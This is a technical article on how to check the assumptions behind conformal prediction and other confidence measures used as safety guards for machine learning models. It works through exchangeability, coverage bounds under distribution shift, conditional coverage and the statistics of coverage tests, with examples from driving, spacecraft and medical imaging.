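# Validating machine learning confidence measures: how to check that the assumptions behind their guarantees hold

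## Confidence measures with proofs, and what the proofs assume

A confidence measure reports how far one can trust a machine learning model's prediction, either as a number or as a set of possible answers. Engineers want such measures wherever a wrong prediction can do harm and a person or a simpler system could step in. Some confidence measures come with a mathematical proof of how often they will be right. The proof applies only if its assumptions hold, chiefly that the inputs met in use resemble the ones used to set the measure up. Whether they hold depends on the roads, hospitals or orbits where the system works, so one cannot prove it mathematically. Validating a confidence measure largely means finding evidence about whether its assumptions hold.

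A car can use a neural network called an object detector to find other road users in camera images. The detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and a confidence value. A guard, a component that triggers a safe response when the detector's output should not be trusted, compares this value with a threshold. If the value is too low, the guard hands control to the driver. Otherwise, the car drives on. This makes many of the detector's mistakes tolerable, because a mistake with low confidence leads to a handover. But if the detector makes a mistake with high confidence, the car acts on it and the driver gets no warning.

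Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at the British safety consultancy Adelard describe two rates that measure this. Their report, written for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), provides templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong with confidence above the threshold, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share it gets right with confidence above the threshold. If the car has a safe fallback, only the remaining error rate measures danger. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, and if the guard hands over on every image, both are zero and the car never drives itself.

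The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating a guard of this general kind on public roads. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla added a "degradation detection system" meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) which conditions the system cannot recognise and how it recognises poor visibility, whether by confidence scores,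 sensor monitoring or other means. The crashes therefore illustrate guards that act too late or not at all, but they are not evidence against any particular confidence measure.

### What a guard does

Engineers use guards because machine learning components are hard to assure. The idea is older than machine learning. Nuclear power plants have protection systems that are simpler than the plant itself, so only a small part of the whole needs a very high degree of trust. Bloomfield and colleagues sort guards by what they check. An environment guard checks the inputs for conditions in which the model performs badly, such as bad weather. A health guard checks the model's internal state, or the stability of its answers, for signs of trouble. A behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs stay within stated limits. When a guard fires, it triggers a recovery action, such as correcting course,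 slowing down, stopping temporarily or aborting the mission.

Some of these checks are easy. A photocell can detect when the light is too poor for a drone's camera, and engineers can confirm on a test bed that the photocell works. Confidence measures are used when the difference from normal conditions is subtle and no single sensor reading reveals it. In those cases the confidence measure is itself statistical, and it needs more assurance than the detector it protects. It may also share the detector's weaknesses. If both depend on the same camera stream, one fault can disable both, and a confidence measure computed from the detector's output always depends on that stream.

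The confidence value that a detector reports by default is a poor basis for a threshold. In YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, this value is the probability that a box contains an object multiplied by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a value of 50% could mean an even chance of an object in a perfectly placed box, or a certain object in a badly placed one. A guard designer needs a number whose meaning is fixed in advance, and conformal prediction provides one.

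### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, if its assumptions hold. The original form compares each new input with all the earlier data, at a computing cost that grows with the square of the amount of data. The split form, also called inductive, needs little more than one run of the model for each new input. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out as an algorithm of four steps, which for a model that chooses among labels look like this:

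1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data and choose a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction for an input. If the model gives each label a probability, one minus that probability will do.
2. Take a calibration set of n labelled examples that played no part in training, and compute the score of each example's true label.
3. Choose an error level α, sort the n scores from smallest to largest, and take as the threshold the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
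4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label, and put into the prediction set each label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose the car's engineers have 99 calibration examples and accept an error level of α = 0.1. Then (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the prediction set contains every label to which the detector gives a probability of at least 0.20. A box with 0.97 for "pedestrian" gets only that label, while a box with 0.55 for "pedestrian" and 0.35 for "cyclist" gets both. If the detector spreads its probability over ten labels and none reaches 0.20, the set is empty.

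A set with two labels can still be useful. If the labels are "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the car may be able to plan a path that is safe for both. The guard can hand over control when the set is empty or has too many labels for the car to plan a path that is safe for all of them.

The formula uses n + 1 to count the new example along with the n calibration examples. With 20 calibration scores, a threshold at the plain 90% mark would be the 18th smallest, and the sets would contain the true label in 18 cases out of 21, or about 86%. The formula gives the 19th smallest, which raises this to about 90.5%. Higher confidence requires more calibration examples. If the error level is one in a thousand and there are fewer than 999 calibration examples, the formula gives a position beyond the largest score, and the set has to include every label for the guarantee to hold.

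The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model or the choice of score, but a bad model produces large sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues still consider the choice of score the most important decision a user makes in practice, because a poor score leads to sets too large to be informative.

### Where exchangeability enters

A method's coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true answer. In the example, adding the score of the new image's true label to the 99 calibration scores gives 100 scores, which can be ranked from smallest to largest if no two are equal. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, which means its rank is at most 90. If the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, the probability of this is 90%, so the coverage is 90%. Chenni, Rathinam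 and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, state the general result that coverage is at least 1 − α and, when no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The proof is arithmetic except for one step, the equal chance of the ranks, which assumes exchangeability. This means that reordering the calibration examples and the new one does not change their joint probability. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, state the assumption as follows: for any collection of N values, all N! orderings are equally likely. The new example therefore "has no special status" among the calibration data, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) puts it, and is no more likely than any other to have the largest score, or the 37th largest.

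The proof requires the scores to have this property, which they do if the examples have it and the same fixed function computes every score. This is why the calibration examples must stay out of training. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so calibration examples used in training would get scores that are too small. The threshold would then be too low, and new examples' scores would exceed it too often.

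The assumption is weak by the standards of statistics. Examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution satisfy it, and so do examples drawn at random without replacement from a finite pool, even though those draws are not independent. Users don't have to know the distribution or assume it has a particular form.

Exchangeability is still a demanding assumption in practice. If 99 video frames come from one drive and the hundredth from another, the hundred frames are not exchangeable, even if both drives were chosen at random, because the 99 share a street and a sky and the other frame is easy to identify. The assumption also fails if the 99 images come from clear days and the new one from fog, in which the detector makes larger errors. The new score then tends to rank high. If it lands above rank 90 in 40 cases out of 100, coverage is 60%.

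Nothing signals this loss, because the threshold stays at 0.80 and the prediction sets keep an ordinary size. Chenni and colleagues describe the same mechanism in software that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation (its pose) from camera images. Reliable labels exist only for computer-generated images, so engineers calibrate on those, but the software must then work on real images taken in orbit. The network errs more on real images. If its confidence does not fall to match, the threshold is too small, and the predicted set misses the true pose more often than the chosen error level allows. This is called a silent failure: the confidence measure looks normal although the answer is wrong, so a guard cannot catch it.

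The proof requires the calibration examples to match the new inputs. It does not require them to come from the same distribution as the training set, although Bloomfield and colleagues write that they must. If engineers trained a detector on Californian roads and calibrated it on Scottish ones, the guarantee could hold in Scotland, though the prediction sets would be larger. If they both trained and calibrated it in California, the two sets would match each other, but the guarantee would no longer hold in Scotland. Checking only that the calibration data resembles the training data therefore does not establish that the guarantee holds for new inputs.

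### A guarantee about the procedure

Even where exchangeability holds, the 90% describes how often the method is right over many uses, not how likely any single prediction is to be right. Shafer and Vovk explain this through betting. Before anyone has seen the data, one can safely offer odds of 19 to 1 that a 95% prediction set will contain the truth. After seeing the data and the set, one may want to withdraw the offer. A set that contains every possible label is certain to be right, for example, and an empty set is certain to be wrong. A method can produce both kinds of set and still be right 95% of the time. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore call the figure confidence in the algorithm rather than in the prediction.

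Coverage of 90% is an average over all the images the car encounters, so the 10% that are not covered may be largely images of pedestrians at night. Coverage for each kind of case, called conditional coverage, needs separate treatment.

A guard often needs one answer and one number instead of a set, and conformal prediction can supply these too, using p-values. The p-value of a label is the fraction of scores, among the calibration scores and the new input's score with that label, that are at least as large as the new input's score. A small p-value means that the label would make the input one of the oddest examples in the collection. The natural single answer is the label with the largest p-value, and Shafer and Vovk attach two numbers to it. Confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, which is the highest level at which the prediction set contains only that label. Credibility is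 the largest p-value, which is also the smallest error level at which the set is empty.

Their example applies the original, unsplit form of the method to measurements of two species of iris. The method uses 24 flowers of known species to classify a 25th, whose sepal length of 6.8 is the longest in the sample. With a score that compares distances to the nearest flower of each species, the p-values are 0.32 for *versicolor* and 0.08 for *setosa*. The method correctly predicts *versicolor*, with 92% confidence and 32% credibility. With a score based on the distance to each species' average length, the flower looks more unusual for both species, and the p-values fall to 0.08 and 0.04. Confidence rises to 96% while credibility drops to 8%.

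So confidence went up because the flower fitted both species worse. Confidence depends only on how firmly the method excludes the runner-up, and the method firmly excludes every label when an input is unlike anything in the calibration set. The same can happen to the car with 99 calibration scores if its camera records an object of a kind that none of the calibration images contained. If "pedestrian" gives the object the third-largest score of the hundred, and every other label would give it a score larger than all 99, the p-values are 0.03 for "pedestrian" and 0.01 for each other label. The guard then receives the answer "pedestrian" with 99% confidence and 3% credibility, and if it checks only the confidence, it lets the car drive on.

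Bloomfield and colleagues warn of this in an appendix on confidence measures, and conclude that a guard would probably have to set a minimum for both confidence and credibility. Their appendix derives credibility from the second most likely label. This is apparently a slip, because credibility would then always equal one minus confidence and add no information. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) defines credibility as the p-value of the chosen label, as do Shafer and Vovk, and the warning makes sense under that definition.

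Low credibility is a useful warning, but an unfamiliar input can also get high credibility. Bloomfield and colleagues expect a credibility threshold to be only "somewhat effective" at catching unfamiliar inputs. One reason is that if the score is one minus the model's probability, credibility depends only on the model's own output. If a detector mistakes a lorry in fog for a road sign and gives "road sign" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03, which is an ordinary value, so the wrong answer gets high credibility. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that if the system adds new inputs to its reference data as it runs, several similar unfamiliar inputs will conform to one another and soon stop looking unusual.

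### The evidence the proofs call for

In conformal prediction, coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true answer. Safety engineers use "test coverage" to mean how fully the test data spans the conditions that matter, such as weather, light, places and kinds of object, which is called test breadth here. A test on 10,000 sunny images can measure coverage very precisely despite having almost no breadth, while a test on 200 images spread over fog, glare, snow and darkness has far more breadth but too few images of each kind to measure coverage well.

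In a passage on sources of evidence for guards, Bloomfield and colleagues note that some confidence measures have formal proofs that depend on assumptions, and they "would expect evidence to verify that these assumptions hold". They think testing and simulation could provide evidence for a confidence measure in most cases. For guards that rely on statistical analysis, they want tests to be supplemented by evidence of performance in trials and simulation. They add that adequate test coverage will probably require diverse data, possibly more extensive than the data used to validate the model itself.

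The passage is expert judgement, hedged with "probably" and "possibly", and it includes no experiment or procedure for carrying out the check. The rank argument still gives good grounds for the judgement. Exchangeability is a relation between the calibration set and inputs the system has not yet received, so inspecting the calibration set alone cannot establish it. The most common kind of test cannot establish it either. If engineers shuffle an archive of images and split it in two, the halves are exchangeable by construction. If they then calibrate on one half and test on the other, coverage will be close to the chosen level whether or not the archive resembles the images the system will receive on the road.

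## What theory says about broken assumptions

Before collecting any test data, engineers can use mathematical analysis to find which assumptions a guarantee depends on and how much a violation can reduce coverage. For conformal prediction, a small violation of exchangeability reduces coverage only slightly, and a simple formula gives an upper bound on the loss.

### The largest possible loss

The formula uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines this as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the event "the score is above 0.7" has probability 0.15 in one distribution and 0.20 in the other, and no other event differs by more, the distance is 0.05. Identical distributions have distance 0, and distributions with no values in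 common have distance 1.

Suppose the calibration scores come independently from one distribution, and the scores of new examples' true labels come from another distribution at distance d from the first. Then coverage in use is at least 1 − α − d. If the chosen level, 1 − α, is 90% and the distance is 0.05, coverage is at least 85%.

Correia and Louizos (2025) derive this bound in a few lines in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new score is at or below the threshold. For any given threshold, the probability of this event differs by at most 0.05 between the calibration distribution and the distribution in use. The probability would be at least 90% if new scores came from the calibration distribution, so it is at least 85% in use.

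The formula can also be used to work out the minimum distance from a drop in coverage. In the earlier example of a car calibrated on clear days, coverage fell from 90% to 60% in fog, so the distance between the clear-day and fog scores must have been at least 0.30.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound, which also covers examples that depend on one another, such as successive video frames. The bound uses the distance between the joint distribution of all the scores before and after the new example is swapped with one of the calibration examples. The loss of coverage is at most the average of this distance over the n calibration examples, multiplied by n/(n + 1). If the data are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change this distribution, so the loss is zero.

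This generality weakens the guarantee. A swap changes two positions instead of one, so the bound is nearly twice as large for independent examples. With 99 calibration examples and a distance of 0.05, the guarantee is about 80% instead of 85%.

Neither bound predicts how much coverage is actually lost, and coverage can rise instead. Barber and colleagues point out that coverage falls if the answers become noisier over time and rises if they become less noisy, and that without further assumptions one cannot tell in advance which will happen.

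The subtraction matters most at low error levels. If a guard's designers choose an error level of 0.1% and the distance is 0.01, the error rate could reach 1.1%, eleven times the chosen level. A shift that hardly matters for 90% prediction sets can therefore greatly weaken a guarantee about rare errors. Barber and colleagues also derive a bound that multiplies the error rate instead of adding to it, but it requires stronger assumptions about the shift.

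### Why the scores matter and not how the inputs look

The prediction set depends on an image only through the scores of the possible labels, so a change in the images affects coverage only if it changes the scores. Suppose the manufacturer fits a new windscreen with a tinted strip along the top. Every new image has the strip and no calibration image does, so the distance between the two distributions of images is 1, the largest possible value. If the detector ignores the top of the image, the scores have the same distribution as before and coverage does not change.

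Barber and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same effect, using a linear regression model whose inputs form a time series and whose noise has the same distribution throughout. Swapping two data points can greatly change the distribution of the full data, but it barely changes the distribution of the model's errors when the number of examples is much larger than the square of the number of input variables and the inputs are not too strongly correlated.

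The opposite case, in which the images look the same but the correct labels change, is more dangerous. Suppose the calibration data labels people on electric scooters as cyclists, and the car then enters a country where traffic rules class them as pedestrians. The detector gives the new correct label a low probability, so its score jumps. Comparing how calibration images and new images look can therefore raise false alarms and miss real losses.

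### When nobody knows the deployment scores

The bound gives a guarantee only if engineers know the distance or an upper limit on it. The distance depends on the scores of true labels, which nobody has while the car is driving. If engineers label images collected from the road, they can count how often the prediction sets contain the true label, and they no longer need the bound. Barber and colleagues call their result meaningless if the distance is very large, and add that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage on data that bear no resemblance to the calibration data. They leave open whether one can tell from a given data set that the loss is likely to be small.

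Estimating the distance from samples is also hard. Two finite samples of decimal numbers rarely share a value, so a literal comparison puts them at distance 1 even if they come from the same source. Correia and Louizos consider the estimate impractical without formulas for the two distributions, and use the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport instead. For scores, this is the smallest average amount by which one has to move the values of one distribution to obtain the other, and one can compute it directly from two samples. The loss of coverage is at most this distance times the peak density of the calibration scores. The density matters because a small move takes a score past many others where the scores lie close together. If the peak density is 5 and the average move is 0.01, coverage falls by at most 0.05.

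But this limit applies to the gap between chosen and actual coverage averaged over all error levels from 0 to 1, and a guard uses only one level. Suppose that, in use, all the scores that would have fallen between the 70th and 90th percentiles of the calibration scores move to just above the 90th percentile. For a chosen coverage of 90%, actual coverage drops to 70%, yet the average gap over all levels is only 0.02. In an appendix, Correia and Louizos also derive bounds for a single level, which a guard designer would need.

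Correia and Louizos's more surprising result needs no labels from the road. A classifier computes a score for every possible label, so the unknown true label's score must lie between the smallest and the largest. Replacing each unknown score with these two extremes gives two distributions that enclose the true one, and these distributions put a limit on the average gap. When a detector is confident, the extremes are far apart. For the lorry in fog that the detector took for a road sign, the smallest score is 0.03 and the largest is close to 1, so the limit provides very little information about this image. Correia and Louizos accept that the limit may be loose, and use it mainly to choose weights for the calibration examples that reduce the gap.

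Getting tighter bounds without labels requires assuming more about the shift. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, assume that each label is as common in use as it was in calibration, that the inputs for each label have moved by no more than a fixed amount, and that a small change in the input changes the classifier's output only a little. The loss at any single level is then at most the peak density times the largest move times the classifier's sensitivity. They consider it natural to assume a limited move where physics constrains the disturbance, as with sensor noise. For a car, these assumptions could easily fail. A route past a school changes how common pedestrians are, and there is no reference value for how far fog moves an image.

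Engineers who expect conditions to drift can also change the method by giving older calibration examples less weight when computing the threshold, as Barber and colleagues do. Suppose each example counts for 0.99 times as much as the next newer one, and conditions changed suddenly 300 examples ago but have been stable since. The guarantee then loses at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percentage points, however large the change was. But with these weights the calibration set never counts for more than 99 fresh examples, so for any error level below 1% the prediction set has to include every label. The car also needs a steady supply of newly labelled images.

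An older method, which Barber and colleagues compare with theirs, weights each calibration example by how common such inputs are in use relative to calibration. This can restore the full guarantee, but only if the engineers know these ratios and the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. In the scooter example, that relation has changed.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

All these results concern marginal coverage, which is an average over all the cases a system handles. Suppose four fifths of a car's images show daylight and one fifth show night, and coverage is 95% by day and 70% by night. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee even though a passenger who travels only at night gets 70% coverage.

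Average coverage also depends on the mix of day and night driving. If the car starts to drive by day and night equally often, coverage falls to 82.5%, although the detector performs exactly as well as before in both conditions. The total variation bound allows for this drop but is very conservative. Moving three tenths of the cases from day to night can produce a distance of up to 0.30, so without further information the bound guarantees only 60% coverage.

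Conditional coverage means that the chosen level holds for every input, not just on average (marginal coverage). *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that these patients make up no more than 5% of the total and coverage for older patients is far enough above 95% to compensate.

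### Why exact conditional coverage is impossible

Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for inputs such as camera images, which practically never repeat exactly. To see why, suppose a method did guarantee 90% coverage for every image, whatever the distribution of the data. Pick any image and any label, such as "horse". Now imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in that the true label is always "horse" for images almost identical to the chosen one, which make up one in a million of all images.

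With 99 calibration examples, the chance that any of them is among these images is less than one in ten thousand. The calibration data are therefore nearly always the same in both worlds, and so is the prediction set for the chosen image. In the second world the guarantee requires this set to contain "horse" at least 90% of the time, so in the real world it must contain "horse" almost as often. This holds however small the group of altered images is, so the real-world rate must in fact be at least 90%. The same reasoning applies to every other label, so with ten labels the set must contain at least nine of them on average, however clear the image is.

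To guarantee conditional coverage when the answer is a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, a prediction interval must have infinite expected length. Barber and colleagues state the result in this form and credit it to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. They also describe a method that achieves conditional coverage. It ignores the data, returning every possible answer 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise.

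The argument fails if the inputs can take only a few values, because the calibration set can then contain many examples of each. It also fails if we assume that answers change smoothly between similar inputs, which rules out the second world. Some methods use smoothness to approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows, but their users need evidence that the smoothness holds, which is hard to get for a neural network's errors on images. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists other ways to relax the goal, including one that assumes the scores come from a mixture of distributions.

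Barber and colleagues investigate whether it would help to weaken the requirement from coverage for every individual to 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to run the ordinary method at 99.5%. It then misses at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if all the misses fall in one group of a tenth, it misses only 5% of that group. The resulting intervals are very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can do better.

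Covering every group is difficult. Since no two inputs are alike, one can form a group by listing the inputs whose true answers happen to be unusual. These inputs can't be identified in advance, so covering them requires intervals wide enough for unusual answers everywhere.

Engineers can avoid this by defining groups beforehand, such as day and night, and computing a separate threshold from each group's calibration images. The rank argument then applies within each group, so both get 90% coverage. Overall coverage also stays at 90% if the mix of day and night images changes, because each group has 90% coverage. Separate thresholds do not help if the night images themselves change, for example when the car moves from lit streets to dark country roads.

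Each group needs its own calibration examples, at least 999 of them for an error level of one in a thousand. Covering 20 combinations of weather and light would therefore need almost 20,000 labelled images, and the rare combinations are the hardest to collect.

If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group and use the largest one among the groups that contain the new input. How well this works depends on how rich the collection of groups is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs from which the collection can pick out every possible subset. If each group consists of similar inputs, defined as all points within some radius of a centre, the dimension is one more than the number of input variables, or about a million for a greyscale image with a million pixels. In a slightly stronger version of the guarantee, which has to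 hold for all exchangeable data, the crude solution is again the best possible if the dimension is at least 2n + 2. The car's engineers would need about half a million calibration images before anything better could be possible. Groups defined by a few named conditions avoid this problem, but the guarantee does not cover conditions that nobody thought to name. Tests on held-out data can search afterwards for groups that were missed.

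### Measures that rest on other assumptions

Other confidence measures avoid exchangeability, or seem to, but each relies on something else that can fail. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) proposes one that needs no calibration data. An attribution measures how much one feature of the input, such as a pixel, contributed to the model's output compared with a baseline, such as an all-black image. The method makes many altered copies of the input by resetting features to their baseline values, and it picks features more often if their attribution is large relative to their value. The confidence is the share of copies to which the model gives the original label. If the model still labels 93 of 100 copies "pedestrian", the confidence is 0.93.

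Bloomfield and colleagues note that the method requires outputs that change continuously with the input and attributions that accurately reflect each feature's contribution. Jha and colleagues assume more specifically that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline, and that a linear term dominates each attribution. From these assumptions they derive that a feature's attribution divided by its value approximates how sensitive the output is to that feature.

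In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, one reviewer doubted this derivation because it drops a second-derivative term without clear justification. The same reviewer objected to the black baseline because black pixels then cannot receive any importance. That could matter for a pedestrian in dark clothes. However, the reviewer found the basic idea promising and did not think the method needed the theorem.

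Engineers can test these assumptions one by one. They can add up the attributions and compare the sum with the change in output. They can also reset pixels and watch the output. The attributions are wrong if resetting the pixels with the largest attributions hardly changes the output, while resetting supposedly unimportant pixels changes the label. Even with correct attributions, the method measures how stable a label is, not how likely it is to be correct. Jha and colleagues found low confidence on unfamiliar and manipulated images, where accuracy was also low. Bloomfield and colleagues question whether this would hold for an unfamiliar input in a region where the model's answer is stable, or for one that gets the same label as the baseline. In the second case, resetting pixels only moves the image closer to an input with the same label, so the confidence may be high for no good reason.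 A collection of stable but wrong answers would refute the link between stability and correctness.

Uncertainty wrappers, as described by Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, estimate a model's error rate from the conditions in which it is used, without looking inside it. A decision tree divides the intended scope of use into regions according to factors such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to a pedestrian. The wrapper then estimates the error rate in each region from labelled data not used to build the tree, and reports an upper limit on this rate at a chosen level of statistical confidence. If the model makes no errors on 300 independent images from a region, the usual binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 1% at 95% confidence, compared with 9.5% for 30 images. A separate model estimates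 the probability that the system has left its intended scope, for instance from its GPS position.

The limits hold only if the calibration data for each region are representative of the inputs the system will meet there. Separate conformal thresholds for named groups rest on a similar assumption, which fails in the same way. If all the calibration images of rain were taken in daytime, the error rate for the rain region does not apply at night. If the error rate in use is clearly above a region's limit, either the assumption is false or the wrapper is assigning inputs to the wrong regions, for example because a rain sensor is faulty.

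The model of the scope can be wrong even if every region's data are good. Gerber and colleagues define the scope of their pedestrian detector as urban driving in Germany with pedestrians up to 25 metres away. A GPS check would accept a German street where the nearest pedestrian is 40 metres away. Accepting even one such input shows that the scope check is incomplete, and the wrapper's limits do not cover that input.

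Learned confidence has no proven guarantee. In the version that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, a neural network outputs a confidence value c between 0 and 1 along with its prediction. During training, the algorithm computes the penalty for errors on a blend of c parts prediction and 1 − c parts true answer. Low confidence therefore reduces the penalty for a wrong answer. A second penalty, with weight k, discourages the network from reporting low confidence everywhere.

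The result lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability. Suppose the network gives the true label a probability of 0.5, and both penalties are negative logarithms. The total penalty on this image is then smallest when c is 2k/(1 + k), which is 0.40 if k is 0.25 and 0.67 if k is 0.5. The same image and prediction can therefore get different confidence values depending on the training setting k. In practice, the training algorithm keeps adjusting k to hold the second penalty near a fixed budget, so the designer's choice of budget affects the overall level of confidence.

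A guard that uses learned confidence depends on a pattern seen in tests, that wrong answers tend to get low confidence values. Bloomfield and colleagues cite experiments in which a threshold on these values effectively separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. If errors in use are as common above the threshold as below it, the pattern no longer holds. Any change to the model can cause this, so engineers have to test and justify the threshold again after each change.

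## Measuring coverage on held-out data

The basic way to test a confidence measure is to compute a prediction set for each of many labelled images not used in training or calibration, then count how many sets contain the true label. If 905 of 1,000 do, the measured coverage is 90.5%.

The test images must be ones that were not used to train the model or set the threshold. If someone mistakenly left the calibration images in the training data, the threshold is too low. The test won't reveal this if the test images were in the training data too, because their scores will be as small as the calibration scores and the measured coverage will be close to 90%.

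### What a pass can show

Engineers who have a single archive of labelled images can randomly split it into calibration and test parts many times, then average the coverage measured on the test parts. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) compares this average with the value from a simulation of the theory and treats a mismatch as a likely fault in the code. For example, a programmer might have picked the wrong position in the sorted list of scores or resized the calibration images differently from the test images.

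Repeated random splits test only the code, so a match between measured and expected coverage is limited evidence. Marques F. (2023) proves in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* that, for exchangeable data without tied scores, the distribution of measured coverage depends only on the error level and the numbers of calibration and test examples. The spread of results is therefore the same for an excellent detector and a useless one, and for images of fog and images of sunshine.

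Engineers learn more by testing the one fixed threshold they will install in the car. Its coverage on images like those in the archive may be above or below 90%, and they can measure it with a large test set. The result is evidence about coverage on the road only if the archive resembles what the car meets there.

### How far coverage strays by chance

In the example with n = 99 calibration images and an error level of α = 10%, another 99 images from the same source would give a slightly different threshold and therefore a different coverage. The guarantee applies to the average coverage over all such draws. The coverage of a single threshold follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is the threshold's position among the n sorted calibration scores.

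With 99 calibration images, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets this size give a threshold with coverage below 85%. With 1,000 calibration images, the standard deviation falls to about 0.95 points. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often engineers draw a calibration set that gives low coverage.

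Marques F. uses the distribution to calculate a table of sample sizes. Engineers need 128 calibration examples for a 95% chance that coverage lies within 5 percentage points of a 90% target. They need 3,448 examples for a margin of 1 point and 13,821 for a margin of half a point.

Coverage varies from one calibration set to another. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) tested a version of split conformal prediction on 50 random calibration sets from each of 11 image datasets, using half of each set to adapt the classifier and half to compute the threshold. Coverage averaged 90.7% for a target of 90%, but it was more than half a percentage point below the target in nearly a quarter of the runs.

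Low error levels make the problem worse. With 999 calibration images and an error level of 0.1%, the threshold is the largest calibration score. The error rate in use is 0.1% on average, but its standard deviation is also about 0.1%, and it has a 14% chance of exceeding 0.2%.

The test images also add error. If the true coverage of a threshold is c, the coverage measured on m independent images has a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/m), which is 0.95 percentage points for c = 90% and 1,000 images. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the true coverage follows a beta distribution, so the measured coverage is a binomial proportion with a beta-distributed mean. Its variance is c̄(1 − c̄)(n + 1 + m)/(m(n + 2)), where c̄ = k/(n + 1) is the average coverage. For large samples this is close to c̄(1 − c̄)(1/n + 1/m).

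The combined standard deviation is 1.3 points with 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 test images. With only 99 calibration images it rises to 3.1 points, and adding test images would hardly reduce it. Engineers should compare a shortfall in coverage with the combined standard deviation to judge whether the method behaves as the theory predicts. They need only the binomial error to estimate the coverage of the threshold they have installed, because that threshold is fixed.

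### A shortfall of 0.8 points

In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) trained three neural networks to sort microscope images of single cells into nine types and averaged their outputs. They computed the conformal thresholds from 1,282 images and tested them on 3,205 others. Coverage fell short of all three targets, at 94.2% for a target of 95%, 89.7% for 90%, and 79.7% for 80%.

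A correct procedure would fall short by at least 0.8 points, as in the first of these results, roughly one time in eight. The standard deviation of the measured coverage is 0.72 points, which combines 0.38 points of binomial variation from the 3,205 test images with 0.61 points from the 1,282 calibration images used to set the threshold. Ignoring the calibration images would make the shortfall look suspicious, at about two standard deviations, which chance would produce only about one time in fifty. The shortfalls at the other two levels are only about a third of a standard deviation. All three results come from the same images, so their agreement in direction adds little evidence of a problem.

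Even this calculation wrongly treats the images as independent. The calibration images come from about 6 patients and the test images from 16, or roughly 200 images per patient. Images from one patient share a blood sample, a stain and perhaps a disease. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of images by 1 + (b − 1)r, where b is the number of images per patient and r is the correlation, between two images of the same patient, in whether the prediction set contains the true label. If r were only 0.05, the calibration set would be equivalent to about 110 independent images and the test set to about 290. The combined standard deviation would then be about 2.4 points, three times the shortfall.

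The shortfall is therefore no evidence of a fault. A result of exactly 95% would likewise have been little evidence that there was no fault, since a true coverage of 92% could easily have produced it. Mehmood and colleagues don't claim to have met the targets. They also warn, about another of their comparisons, that statistics computed per image overstate precision when the images come from only 16 patients.

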